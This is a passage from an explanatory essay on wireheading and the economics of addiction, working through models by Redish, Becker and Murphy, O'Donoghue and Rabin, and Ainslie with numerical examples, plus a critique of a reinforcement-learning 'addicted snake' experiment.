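The groups were small, but the result suggests that Redish's surge may be the wrong description of wireheading by laser. A false error of natural size could drive learning without being very rewarding, whereas the unnaturally fast stimulation in many self-stimulation experiments may be a very large reward, whose learned value climbs high and then levels off. The Geneva mice fit that pattern better than one in which value keeps growing. Stronger stimulation attracted many of them, but weak stimulation was no more attractive after a month.

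For drugs, the runaway model may still describe a minority of cases. Redish now treats it as one of several ways decision-making can fail, and thinks that most animals in drug experiments are keeping the drug at a preferred level, much as they would with food. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (Dezfouli et al., 2009) modifies his model so that long-term use raises the standard a reward has to exceed, which makes the model compatible with blocking for cocaine.

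Even measuring the value of a drug is difficult. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) reports an attempt to measure precisely how much rats prefer sweet water to cocaine. Yet rats with this preference will still press a lever more times for cocaine. Redish suggests that the two tests draw on different brain systems, one for habit when rats press a lever and one for comparing outcomes when they choose. If so, a rat doesn't have a single value for cocaine that could be used to test a model.

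### Wanting without liking

In the worked example, the learned value of the drug passes 100 while each dose still delivers 10. A learner like this is drawn more and more strongly to the drug, even though each dose is no better than the last.

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found a similar separation in rats, whose faces show recognisable signs of pleasure and disgust. Changing the rats' dopamine affected how strongly a reward reinforced their behaviour but did not change their facial expressions, whereas changing their opioid signals did. They concluded that "wanting" depends on dopamine and "liking" on other brain chemicals.

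Redish regards the learned value in his model as closer to wanting than to liking. But wanting can also change without any new learning. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) describe the pull of a cue as a product of what the animal has learned and the state of its brain when it meets the cue again. A cue could therefore suddenly become much more compelling, whereas in Redish's basic model it gains value only through further experience.

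Drug users often report something like this separation. *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) lists it among the facts that any theory of addiction should explain. With long use of most addictive drugs, the high weakens even at larger doses, yet users continue compulsively. Some say they are chasing highs that they remember but can no longer reach.

This makes it hard to write down the payoffs of a wireheading game, because economists usually infer what people value from what they choose. Thousands of presses an hour show that the current strongly reinforces pressing, but not whether the animal enjoys it or is miserable, as Pearce believes. Heath's patient B-19 pressed constantly and reported pleasure, while the man with epilepsy pressed most for a sensation that mainly frustrated him.

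### An addicted snake?

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) was an early attempt to apply Redish's model to artificial agents. The researchers used the video game Snake, in which a snake moves around a grid and grows by one square whenever it eats a seed. The game ends if the snake hits a wall or its own body. They added a "drug" fruit worth $k$ times as much as a seed, but eating it made the snake grow by several squares, which left less room for later meals.

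They called the snake addicted if it preferred the drug even though eating it led to a worse position. Let a seed be worth $r$, and let $V$ be the value of the position after eating one. The position after eating the drug is worth only $V/l$, where $l$ is greater than 1. The snake prefers the drug if

$$kr + \gamma \frac{V}{l} > r + \gamma V$$

or, after rearranging, if

$$(k-1)\,r > \gamma V \left(1 - \frac{1}{l}\right).$$

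On an $n$ by $n$ grid, a snake that starts with length $L_0$ can eat at most $n^2 - L_0$ seeds before it fills the board, so $V$ cannot exceed $r(n^2 - L_0)$. The right-hand side is largest when $V$ reaches this limit and the drug leaves the snake with no future at all. If the extra reward outweighs even that loss, the snake is sure to prefer the drug:

$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > n^2 - L_0$$

The experiment used an 8 by 8 grid, a starting length of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9. These values make the right-hand side of the condition 60, so $k$ has to be more than 55. Behzadan and colleagues set $k$ to 1.5 in one version and 6 in another. At $k = 6$ the left-hand side is only about 5.6, so the condition is not met, although they stated that it was. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a snake might still prefer the drug at $k = 6$, but the experiment does not test the condition.

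The results were also weak. The researchers trained each kind of snake 20 times, for up to 22,000 iterations. Snakes for which the drug had no effect scored higher than those that could get a reward from it. But the rewarding drug also made a snake 4 or 8 squares longer each time, which makes the game harder for any player. The snakes that could get drug rewards ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that these snakes had settled on a mediocre strategy that better exploration during training could fix.

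Calling this snake addicted is also problematic. It eats the drug when doing so brings the larger total discounted reward, which is what it was trained to maximise. Its behaviour is bad only by another standard, such as the undiscounted final score. The experiment leaves out the part of Redish's model that distorts learning, because the drug is an ordinary reward with no surge and no floor. The snake also has no access to its own reward signal and can only eat a fruit that the designers chose to score highly.

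### Drug use as a mistake

Redish's learner always acts on its values, even though the drug has corrupted them. Bernheim and Rangel instead propose that a person's preferences may be sound but the person sometimes fails to act on them. They developed this explanation in two working papers in 2002 and published a version in 2004.

Many addicts say that using the drug is a mistake, sometimes while they are taking it. Familiar places and smells set off cravings, and addicts who move away relapse less. American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed far less often after coming home than other young male addicts did, plausibly because home held fewer reminders of the drug. Failed attempts to quit are common. In 2000, 41 per cent of American smokers stopped for at least a day in an attempt to quit, but only 4.7 per cent managed more than three months.

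*Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) gives the model in full. A person begins each period in a "cold" mode, in which he considers every option and correctly foresees the consequences. He can use the drug, try to abstain on his own, or pay to enter rehabilitation, which guarantees that he abstains for that period. If he tries to abstain on his own, a cue may tip him, with probability $p_s$, into a "hot" mode, in which he fixates on the high and uses the drug regardless of his plan. Here $s$ is his addictive state, which rises by one step with each period of use and falls by one with each period of abstention, though never back to the state of someone who has not tried the drug. For the most destructive drugs, as $s$ rises, $p_s$ rises too and his life gets worse whether he uses or abstains.

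Suppose that the chance of a lapse is 5 per cent a day and, for simplicity, stays there. He will get through any one day with a probability of 95 per cent, but through 30 days in a row with a probability of only about 21 per cent. So he can abstain easily in the short run and still fail repeatedly, although he has wanted to stop all along. The model also explains when he will pay for help. Rehabilitation is worth its cost $c_s$ if

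$$p_s \times (\text{loss from a lapse}) > c_s,$$

where the loss is how much worse off he expects to be if he uses the drug instead of abstaining.

Planned use in the cold mode can be part of an equilibrium because the person has weighed the consequences and still prefers the drug, but a lapse in the hot mode can't be, because he would be better off not using even by the preferences he holds at that moment. If Bernheim and Rangel are right, part of addiction is therefore not an equilibrium choice, and the person can only plan around his lapses as he would around an illness. Changing the payoffs has little effect on someone who isn't weighing them. In their idealised economy, taxing the drug does more harm than leaving it alone, and making people order it one period in advance works better than either because they then don't buy it in the hot mode.

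The assumption that a person in the hot mode always uses is a deliberate simplification and probably too strong. Some lapses must respond to incentives, since addicts take less cocaine when offered enough money to refuse it. Applying the model to direct stimulation is an inference. A switch carried everywhere would be a constant cue, so the chance of a lapse could be high. Portenoy's patient, who begged her family to limit her access to her stimulator and later demanded it back, behaved much as the model would predict.

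Her behaviour also fits a rival account by the economist George Loewenstein, who similarly distinguishes hot from cold states but holds that a person in a hot state acts on different preferences. On that view, she was making a choice when she demanded the device back, and her earlier self, who had begged her family to take it away, was a different player in the same game.

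## Addiction as a game between a person's present and future selves

George Loewenstein's account splits Portenoy's patient into two players, but the best-known economic theory of addiction has only one. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) describes an addict who foresees the consequences of every dose and takes it because he prefers the whole course of the addiction to going without. Niven's ordinary current addict fits this description, since he knew what the droud would do to him and chose it anyway.

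### Addiction as a consistent plan

In Becker and Murphy's model, use builds up an addiction level, which fades unless further use replenishes it. For a harmful drug, a higher level makes life worse but also makes the next dose more worthwhile. They call a good potentially addictive for a particular person if using more of it now leads him to use more of it later. A growing appetite is not enough for that, because someone who looks ahead also takes account of the growing harm. In the simplest version of the model, the appetite wins if

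$$(r + 2d)\,A > H$$

where $A$ is how much a higher addiction level raises the value of another dose, $H$ is how sharply the harm accelerates as the level rises, $r$ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, and $d$ is the rate at which the level fades. Impatient people are therefore easier to addict. Fast fading has the same effect, since each dose then does less lasting damage.

A *steady state* is a level at which the person uses just enough to replace what fades. Suppose a tenth of the level fades each week, so that someone at level 100 needs 10 doses a week to stay there. If he wants exactly 10, he stays at 100. But suppose he would want 13 doses at level 110, where 11 would hold it steady, and only 7 at level 90, where he would need 9. The steady state at 100 is then unstable, because a small push up or down sends him towards heavy use or abstinence. If the pull of past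 use weakens at high levels, heavy use eventually settles at a second steady state, which is stable. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke or take cocaine in small, regular amounts.

A temporary shock can push someone permanently over the threshold. A soldier who takes heroin under the stress of war may come home so addicted that continuing is now his best plan, although he would never have started in peacetime. Critics had objected that an earlier version of the theory portrays addicts as happy, when many are miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often turn to drugs because they are unhappy, and would be even more unhappy without them.

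The theory also explains why people end strong addictions abruptly. When present and future use strongly reinforce each other, someone who plans to use little later has little reason to use much now, so he stops immediately when quitting becomes the best plan. Failed attempts to quit are harder to explain. Becker and Murphy treat them as a search for a less painful method, and compare smokers who say they want to stop but cannot with single people who say they want to marry but cannot.

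Smokers look ahead to some extent. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person in the United States had fallen by 34 per cent eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. But a person can look ahead and still fail to stick to a plan. If the addict's plan is consistent, his heavy use may be stable without being a bad equilibrium, because he could not reach any outcome he would prefer. A consistent plan is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of Portenoy's patient, who kept reversing her own decisions.

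### When later selves want something else

Economists usually model such reversals with *present bias*, an extra weight on the present moment. If $u_t$ is how well off a person is in period $t$, then in that period he tries to maximise

$$u_t + \beta\,(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots)$$

Here $\delta$ is the ordinary discount factor for each period of delay, and $\beta$, which is below 1, further reduces the value of all future payoffs. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to model generations that care about their descendants, and David Laibson applied it to a single person in the 1990s.

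Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.9. A person who is offered 10 now or 15 next period takes the 10, because the 15 is worth only 6.75 to him now. If the choice is between 10 in ten periods and 15 in eleven, he prefers the 15, because $\beta$ halves both amounts and the 15 is still worth more after one extra period of discounting by $\delta$. When the tenth period arrives, he takes the 10 instead, so his earlier and later selves disagree even though he has learned nothing new.

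O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, offer such a person an addictive product that costs no money. In each period he either takes a "hit" or refrains. His addiction level $k$ then changes according to

$$k_{t+1} = \theta k_t + a_t$$

where $a_t$ is 1 if he hits and 0 if he refrains, and the persistence $\theta$ is the share of the old level that carries over. In the simplest form of their model, his payoff for the period is

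$$u_t = \begin{cases} x - \rho k_t & \text{if he hits} \\ -(\rho + \sigma)\,k_t & \text{if he refrains.} \end{cases}$$

A person gets pleasure $x$ from a hit. Past use harms him by $\rho$ for each unit of addiction, whether he hits or refrains now. This harm includes poor health, trouble at work, and tolerance, which is the fading enjoyment of each dose. If he refrains, he also suffers withdrawal pain of $\sigma$ per unit of addiction. As his addiction deepens, hitting becomes less pleasant, but refraining gets worse even faster.

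O'Donoghue and Rabin compare three types of people. A time-consistent person has no present bias ($\beta = 1$) and behaves like Becker and Murphy's planner. A *naif* has present bias but believes he will be time-consistent from the next period on. A *sophisticate* has the same bias but predicts his own behaviour correctly. Only the sophisticate plays a game against his later selves, because the naif assumes they will carry out his plan. In a *Markov perfect equilibrium* of that game, each self's choice depends only on the current addiction level, and no self gains by choosing differently.

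### Two equilibria from the same payoffs

The game is easy to solve when $\theta = 0$, meaning that only the last period's choice carries over. The person is then either unaddicted ($k = 0$) or addicted ($k = 1$), and a single period without a hit clears the addiction. A period must therefore be long enough for withdrawal to end, perhaps a year. The invented values $x = 1$, $\rho = 2$, $\sigma = 4$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$ give the following payoffs for one period.

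| | Hit | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaddicted** | 1 | 0 |
| **Addicted** | −1 | −6 |

A payoff of 1 in every future period adds up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 after ordinary discounting, and present bias halves that to 4.5.

Suppose an unaddicted sophisticate expects all his later selves to hit whatever he does. If he hits, he gets 1 now and −1 in every later period, which is worth 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. If he refrains, he gets 0 now, the next self gets 1 from a first hit, and all the selves after that get −1, which is worth 0.5 × (0.9 − 8.1) = −3.6. He therefore hits. An addicted self with the same expectation also hits, because hitting is worth −5.5 and refraining is worth −9.6. Every self's expectation is therefore correct, so constant hitting is an equilibrium.

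Suppose he expects to abstain whenever he is unaddicted and to keep hitting whenever he is addicted. If he is unaddicted, refraining is worth 0 and one hit would start a lifelong addiction worth −3.5, so he refrains. If he is addicted, continuing is worth −5.5 and quitting −6, so he continues. This strategy is also an equilibrium, and an unaddicted person who follows it never starts.

Constant hitting is destructive in the full sense because the first self gets −3.5 and each later self gets −5.5, when all of them could have had 0. As on the farm where pressing alone earns a neighbour's contempt, there is both a good and a bad equilibrium, and expectations determine which one the players reach.

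The next table shows how much each type of person values each choice, given his preferences and beliefs at the time. In each pair, he picks the choice with the higher value.

| | Unaddicted: hit | Unaddicted: refrain | Addicted: hit | Addicted: refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | −4.4 | 0 | −6.4 | −6 |
| Naif | −1.7 | 0 | −3.7 | −6 |
| Sophisticate who expects constant hitting | −3.5 | −3.6 | −5.5 | −9.6 |
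| Sophisticate who expects to abstain unless addicted | −3.5 | 0 | −5.5 | −6 |

The time-consistent person never starts, and he quits if he is already addicted. The naif does not start either. If he is already addicted, however, he compares quitting now, worth −6, with taking one more hit and quitting next period, worth −1 − 2.7 = −3.7. He puts off quitting, and next period he makes the same comparison and puts it off again.

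### What a stronger stimulus does

The model can represent a more intense drug or current as a higher $x$. Hitting now always gives the present self $x$ immediately, and if the next self will hit anyway, it lowers that self's payoff by $\rho$. Constant hitting is therefore an equilibrium whenever $x$ is at least $\beta\delta\rho$, which is 0.9 here.

For the abstinent equilibrium to hold, an unaddicted self must prefer abstaining to a lifelong addiction, which requires $x + 4.5(x - 2) \le 0$, so $x$ can be at most about 1.64. An addicted self must also prefer continuing to quitting, which requires $5.5(x - 2) \ge -6$, so $x$ must be at least about 0.91. An unaddicted time-consistent person starts only if $x + 9(x - 2) \ge 0$, or $x \ge 1.8$.

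| Pleasure of a hit | Sophisticate's equilibria | Unaddicted time-consistent person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 to 1.64 | Constant hitting, or abstaining unless addicted | Abstains |
| 1.64 to 1.8 | Constant hitting only | Abstains |
| Above 1.8 | Constant hitting only | Hits |

The table covers only *pure* equilibria, in which no self chooses at random. As the stimulus gets stronger, the good equilibrium disappears before addiction becomes worthwhile for someone without present bias. At $x = 1.7$, for example, starting a lifelong addiction is worth 0.35 to the first self, but would be worth −1 without present bias. Each later self gets −1.65, compared with 0 if every self abstained. The first self gains at the later selves' expense, so this equilibrium is not destructive in the strict sense. Changing expectations won't help, because the first self would start even if he could choose all his later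 actions.

The threshold in Becker and Murphy's theory also appears in this example. When $x$ is between 1.4 and 1.8, a time-consistent person would not start but would continue if already addicted. At $x = 1.5$, starting is worth −3 to him, while an addict gets −5 from continuing and −6 from quitting.

With a weaker stimulus, naive and sophisticated addicts behave differently. At $x = 0.5$, an addicted person with present bias would rather quit now, at −6, than never, at −8.25. The naif still never quits, because quitting next period always looks better, at −4.2. A sophisticate cannot stick to one rule for every period in which he is addicted. If he expected to quit next period, he would wait, and if he expected never to quit, he would quit now. He can, however, keep to a schedule in which every seventh period is a quitting date, because missing one would mean waiting seven more periods,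 which is worth slightly less than −6.

When the researchers strengthened the stimulation, about half of the Geneva mice tested switched from fat to the laser, roughly as expected from a rise in $x$. But an animal that only compared two immediate rewards would also switch, so the result is not evidence that mice play a game with their future selves. Stronger stimulation might also raise $\rho$ and $\sigma$, which would move all the thresholds.

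### Can foresight cause addiction?

At $x = 1$, the naif never starts, while the sophisticate may hit for ever, because they expect different behaviour from their future selves. The naif is sure that he would quit next period, so he weighs the full pain of withdrawal, 6, against the hit. Discounted to the present, that pain is 2.7, which is more than the hit is worth. A sophisticate who expects to hit next period anyway counts only the harm of 2, which is 0.9 after discounting.

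O'Donoghue and Rabin call this the *pessimism effect*. Foresight also has an opposing *incentive effect*. A person who knows that one hit would lead to many more may refrain to protect his later selves. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that when the drug's appeal never changes, sophisticates are more likely than naifs to become addicted, but also more likely to quit an established addiction.

The pessimism effect can be very harmful. O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate that, with a moderate present bias ($\beta = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.95$, with periods of about a year), an unaddicted sophisticate can lose up to 3.8 times the lasting harm that one hit causes to someone who keeps hitting. Most of this loss comes from deciding one hit at a time, since a person with the same bias who had to make all his choices at the start would lose at most 0.23 times that harm.

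The result depends on which equilibrium the selves play. O'Donoghue and Rabin select one by assuming that life has a known last period. The last self hits because he has no future to consider. The self before him knows this, so he weighs a pleasure of 1 against a loss of 0.9 and hits as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier self, so they all hit, however long the life is.

López (2006), in *Addiction and Self-Control*, objects that nobody knows which period will be their last. Without a known end, the chain of reasoning cannot start, and the abstinent equilibrium survives. He summarizes the logic of that equilibrium as "I won't hit because if I do it I will do it forever", and argues that a person's selves would not settle on an equilibrium that is worse for them when a better one is available. If they choose the better one, foresight no longer causes addiction in cases like the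 worked example.

López assumes that some addiction always carries over ($\theta$ above 0), so a person who has taken a hit never returns to an addiction level of exactly zero. He admits that this makes the equilibrium fragile, because any slip starts the addiction for good. For some payoffs, he finds a more forgiving equilibrium, in which the person takes an occasional hit but stops before the addiction level passes a point of no return.

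His other argument is weaker. He reasons that if foresight made addiction more likely, campaigns warning people about loss of control would backfire. He counts the wide use of such campaigns in his favour, but governments can run campaigns that do not work.

López is right that nothing in the payoffs forces an unaddicted person into the bad equilibrium at $x = 1$. Whether people reach the good one depends on what they believe, and the selves cannot meet to agree on it as two farmers could. Someone who has never tried the drug can easily believe that he will abstain, but someone who has broken five resolutions has good reason to expect that he will break the sixth.

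### Why the worst harm needs some naivety

O'Donoghue and Rabin don't think foresight explains many severe addictions either. A sophisticate gives up on resisting in advance only if he expects the drug to tempt him for the rest of his life, even after long abstinence. They think it more realistic that the temptation is strongest in youth, or after a divorce or a death, and fades later. If it fades enough, a sophisticate who stays clean through the dangerous period knows he will stay clean afterwards, so he is never more likely to take the drug than a naif.

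They show this with $\rho = 3$, $\sigma = 9$ and the same $\beta$ and $\delta$ as above. If a hit is always worth 1.7, the sophisticate hits forever and the naif never does. But suppose the first hit is worth 8, perhaps because friends are watching, and every later one is worth 1. The naif expects to hit once and then quit, which is worth 8 − 5.4 = 2.6, so he hits. Next period, quitting is worth −12 to him and one more hit followed by quitting is worth −7.4, so he hits again, and he never stops. The sophisticate foresees that he would never quit. A first hit followed by lifelong addiction is worth 8 − 9 = −1 to him, so he refuses.

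The same reasoning limits Becker and Murphy's account of stress. Suppose a drug has no appeal in normal times, but a traumatic event makes abstaining more painful by 10 for one period. With $\theta = 0$ and the same $\beta$ and $\delta$, O'Donoghue and Rabin's formulas put an upper limit on each type's loss from the event. A time-consistent person can lose at most 10, a sophisticate 20, and a naif 110. Stress can start a lifelong addiction in anyone, but only a naif's addiction can be far worse than the trauma itself.

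Smokers' responses to cigarette prices provide some evidence of naivety. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, if $\delta$ is 0.95, a permanent price rise should affect a time-consistent smoker who plans to smoke for life about 20 times as much as a rise that lasts a year. A naif who always intends to quit soon cares only about the current price, so both rises should affect him equally. In 1994, Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy estimated that the permanent rise had only 1.2 to 1.35 times the effect. If smokers were time-consistent, this estimate would imply that they discount the future by 56 to 223 per cent a year, but the three concluded that their data were too coarse to measure the discount rate.

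Naivety is a more believable explanation than such extreme impatience, but O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against making too much of the comparison because their model allows only all-or-nothing use. Most other findings don't distinguish between the two theories. For instance, both predict that smokers cut down when they expect prices to rise.

### Selves with no memory, and selves that act at once

The sophisticate knows his addiction level and cares somewhat about his future. *Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game* (Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung, 2009) examines selves that do neither. (Loewenstein here is the neuroscientist Yonatan, not the economist George.) The paper starts from the *matching law*, a regularity that Richard Herrnstein found in the choices of animals and people. Over many trials, subjects tend to divide their choices so that every option they use yields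 the same average reward per choice, even when another division would earn more in total.

Loewenstein and his co-authors prove that equilibria take this form when each self doesn't know what earlier selves did and gives no weight to later ones. One of their examples is a model of addiction. If someone has used a drug on a fraction $p$ of recent days, using it today yields a payoff of $0.9 - 0.7p$, and doing something else yields $0.5 - 0.2p$. Drug use therefore lowers the payoffs from both options, but it lowers the drug's payoff faster.

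The two rewards are equal, at 0.34 each, when the person uses the drug on 80 per cent of days ($p = 0.8$). If he cuts down to 70 per cent, the drug yields 0.41 and the alternative 0.36, so he is drawn back to using it more. If he goes above 80 per cent, the alternative yields more, so he is drawn back to using it less. The equilibrium is therefore stable, but it is a bad one, because he would average 0.52 by using the drug on only 20 per cent of days and 0.5 by never using it.

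Loewenstein and colleagues warn against taking the forgetful selves literally, because people and animals do remember their choices and care about the future. They may be unable to work out how their choices affect their future, and a learner that shifts towards whichever option has recently been more rewarding than average will end up with the same pattern of choices. If so, information can help people escape some of these traps. In a 1986 experiment by Herrnstein and colleagues, people who were told how their choices affected later rewards moved towards the better division. Information would not help the sophisticate, who already understands his situation.

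Selves can also compete at the same moment. *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) models an "Ego" that divides a person's money, time or attention between an impulsive "Hot" self and a "Cold" self with broader concerns. Both benefit from everything the person consumes, but Hot cares relatively more about a temptation such as chocolate. In one example, Hot would spend 70 per cent of the budget on the temptation if it controlled the whole budget, and Cold would spend 40 per cent. Ego, who cares about the happiness of both, gives Cold between 30 and 60 per cent of the budget. Hot then spends its entire share on the temptation and Cold spends none of its share on it, so neither gets the combination it wants.

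The model may fit an addict less well than someone who rations his indulgences. It covers a single decision, so indulging today does not strengthen tomorrow's Hot self. Liu and colleagues mention the struggle to quit smoking only as a possible extension. They also assume that both selves always want at least a little of each good, which is doubtful for direct stimulation, given the rats that starved beside their food.

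### Which assumptions hold for an electrode

None of these models covers direct stimulation, so applying them to an electrode is an inference. The main uncertainty is how today's stimulation affects tomorrow's payoffs. Becker and Murphy's definition is the strictest on this point. If past stimulation did not make further stimulation more worthwhile, $A$ would be zero and the electrode would not count as addictive, however hard a rat pressed for it.

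Tolerance matters most in the matching model. If the drug always yielded 0.9, however often the person had used it, he would use it every day and get the highest possible average reward, so there would be no trap. An electrode without tolerance is therefore harmless in this model unless 0.9 is an inaccurate measure of what he cares about, for example because the current produces wanting without much liking.

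O'Donoghue and Rabin's model is less sensitive to tolerance, because tolerance is only one part of $\rho$. Even if an electrode never lost its effect, its user could still lose his job and his friends. But if those losses were small, pressing might be a good choice. With $x = 1$, even a time-consistent person would press for life once $\rho$ fell below about 1.1.

Less obviously, the abstinent equilibrium depends on the pain of withdrawal. Suppose that $\rho$ is still 2 but stopping causes no extra pain, so that $\sigma = 0$. Each press is then worth 1 to the present self and lowers the next self's payoff by 2, which the present self counts as 0.9. He presses whatever he expects later selves to do, and so does every self after him. They all end up worse off than if they had all abstained, just as the farmers do in the original prisoner's dilemma. The threat of lifelong relapse can't sustain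 abstinence because it is not credible. An addicted self could quit without extra pain and would rather do so than continue for ever. Naivety makes no difference either, since each press harms the next self by the same amount whatever that self does.

An electrode that was easy to give up could therefore be harder to resist than a drug with severe withdrawal, at least for someone with strong present bias. With less bias, the result reverses. If $\beta$ were 0.6, the present self would weigh the later harm from a press at 1.08 and never press. Present bias probably matters more for electrodes than for most drugs, because the reward arrives at once and the neglected job or friendship suffers later.

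The models also assume that a person's underlying preferences stay the same. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge harm by what people would want from a distance, without present bias, which makes sense only if they would want much the same thing before and after the first hit. Hibbard predicted that methamphetamine would make him stop caring about his wife. His preferences themselves would then have changed, rather than his later self having given in to a temptation he regrets, and the formula cannot determine which self's preferences should count.

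Nobody has measured $\rho$ or $\sigma$ for a person with an electrode. Portenoy's patient showed signs of both, but her chronic pain makes them hard to interpret. If the pain returned whenever she stopped, it would have looked just like withdrawal. Someone who used an electrode only for pleasure might find it much easier to stop.

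## How personal rules, outside commitments and a redesigned reward could prevent addiction

In the hit-or-refrain example, a person with present bias can abstain if he believes that one hit would lead to a lifetime of them. Many personal rules, such as "I never drink", may work this way. A rule requires no money or outside help, but it fails once the person stops believing in it. He could instead let someone else restrict his choices, or alter his brain so that the temptation is weaker.

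### Why one cigarette can matter

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, explains willpower without assuming any special mental strength. He starts from a different formula for impatience. The formula with $\beta$ and $\delta$ gives extra weight to the present and then shrinks later payoffs at a steady rate. Ainslie argues that value falls along a *hyperbolic* curve, steeply at first and then more and more slowly:

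$$\text{present value} = \frac{\text{value if immediate}}{1 + m \times \text{delay}}$$

where $m$ measures impatience. In experiments he cites, people who preferred 50 dollars in one year to 100 dollars in three years often did not prefer 50 dollars in four years to 100 in six. If $m$ is 2 per year, the first two sums are worth 16.7 and 14.3 dollars today, so the smaller one wins. The other two are worth 5.6 and 7.7, so the larger one wins. The formula with $\beta$ and $\delta$ cannot produce this reversal if its periods last a year or less, because $\beta$ then reduces all four sums equally and the larger sum always takes two years longer.

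Suppose a man with an $m$ of 1 per day can have a drink each evening, worth 6 at once, or skip it and feel better the next day, worth 10. In the evening, the next day's 10 is worth only 5 to him, so he drinks. But if he had to make one choice for four evenings, he would abstain, because drinking every evening is worth 6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 12.5, while abstaining is worth 5 + 3.3 + 2.5 + 2 = 12.8. Only the first drink is immediate, and for the other three evenings he prefers the larger reward.

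But he doesn't have to choose for all four evenings at once. He would most like to drink tonight and abstain on the other three, as the next table shows. It gives the value of each combination to tonight's self.

| | Later selves abstain | Later selves drink |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstain tonight** | 12.8 | 11.5 |
| **Drink tonight** | 13.8 | 12.5 |

Drinking tonight is worth 1 more than abstaining, whatever the later selves do, and each of them will face the same temptation. This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players in such a game usually cooperate because a cheated partner can retaliate, but tomorrow's self has no reason to punish today's. Ainslie replaces retaliation with self-prediction. If the man sees tonight's choice as a test case for all the others, drinking tonight makes him expect to drink tomorrow, and tomorrow's self will then see little point in abstaining. He therefore compares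 abstaining every night, worth 12.8, with drinking every night, worth 12.5, and abstains. Ainslie calls this process *intertemporal bargaining*.

He illustrates it with a thought experiment called Monterosso's problem. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse the cigarette she is craving. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, she has no reason to refuse it either, because one cigarette will do her little harm. She has a reason to refuse it only if she thinks that this choice affects whether she smokes in the future.

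The weakness of the theory is that the choice affects her future only because she believes it does. If tomorrow's self decided to overlook one cigarette, the bargain would fail. Ainslie accepts this and concludes that nobody can predict a person's choices from the payoffs alone, because small changes in how she interprets a choice can reverse it.

Ainslie also thinks that bundles of choices have this power only if people discount hyperbolically. In one of his examples, four rewards of 10 arrive ten time units apart, and the first is ten units away. A hyperbolic and a steady discounter both value the first reward at 1, but the hyperbolic discounter values all four at 2.15 and the steady one at 1.11. The comparison depends on making the steady discounter so impatient that a reward loses about 90 per cent of its value with every ten units of delay. In the hit-or-refrain example, long-run discounting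 is much milder, and the fear of lifelong addiction is enough to sustain abstinence without a hyperbolic curve. Ainslie grants that mild discounting would have this effect, but replies that people are born impatient and have to learn such patience, largely by making rules.

### Evidence that people treat choices as precedents

In 2001, the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students five choices, several days apart, between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. Far more students took the larger sums when they had to make all five choices at the start than when they made each one separately. The same happened with slices of pizza. A third group chose freely each time, but the researchers told them that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. This group's patience fell between that of the other two. Ainslie and John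 Monterosso later found that rats also waited more often for a larger amount of sugar water when one choice determined the next three trials.

Only the third group of students provides evidence about personal rules, because the rats and the students who settled everything at the start could not change their minds. The third group may have taken the researchers' remark as a hint about how to behave. But in a later experiment, the same remark made smokers more patient but not non-smokers. A wish to please the researchers would not by itself explain that difference. Ainslie suggests that the non-smokers already had their impulses under control.

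If choices are precedents, a lapse should do harm because of what the person thinks it means. Ainslie's *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* (2013) cites an experiment in which alcoholic volunteers drank either an alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo. Those who believed they had drunk alcohol felt more craving, but the alcohol itself did not cause craving. This is evidence against the idea that the first drink causes relapse by chemically increasing appetite. It doesn't show that breaking a rule caused the craving, since just thinking about alcohol might have caused it.

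Rules also seem to work best when they are easy to state. According to Ainslie, most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics do, but only 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off for long. He attributes the difference partly to the clear line between smoking and not smoking, which a dieter lacks because he has to eat something. Hunger could explain the difference just as well. Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath are a better comparison, because the same people smoke on other days. They report that abstaining takes little effort. Their community also expects them to abstain, so the rule is not purely personal.

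### What rules cost

Anyone who treats a drink as a precedent gains by finding a reason why this one doesn't count. If the man in the table can persuade himself that New Year's Eve is an exception, he gets the 13.8. His birthday may then seem an exception too, and after that Saturdays. Ainslie regards such rationalisation as a natural product of personal rules, because someone without a rule would have nothing to get around. For the same reason, people may avoid noticing their lapses. They may also stop applying the rule on one kind of occasion to protect it elsewhere, like the smoker who says he *has* to smoke after a meal.

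Rules can also become too strict. A person who is unsure how he will later judge a choice has a reason to keep well away from temptation, and he may come to treat even approaching it as a lapse. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, reach a similar conclusion from a different theory, in which people remember their past motives imperfectly and so judge their own willpower by what they did. Because a lapse would be evidence of weakness, people may adopt excessively rigid rules to avoid one.

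After many failures, an addict may no longer believe any promise he makes to himself. *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* compares this to bankruptcy. It argues that punishment does less good than policymakers expect because an extra incentive to quit does not restore the addict's credibility with himself. Alcoholics Anonymous advises its members to resolve to stay sober one day at a time. According to Ainslie, this helps because a promise for one day requires very little trust, though he does not claim that this shows the programme is effective.

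### A line with a trap on the other side

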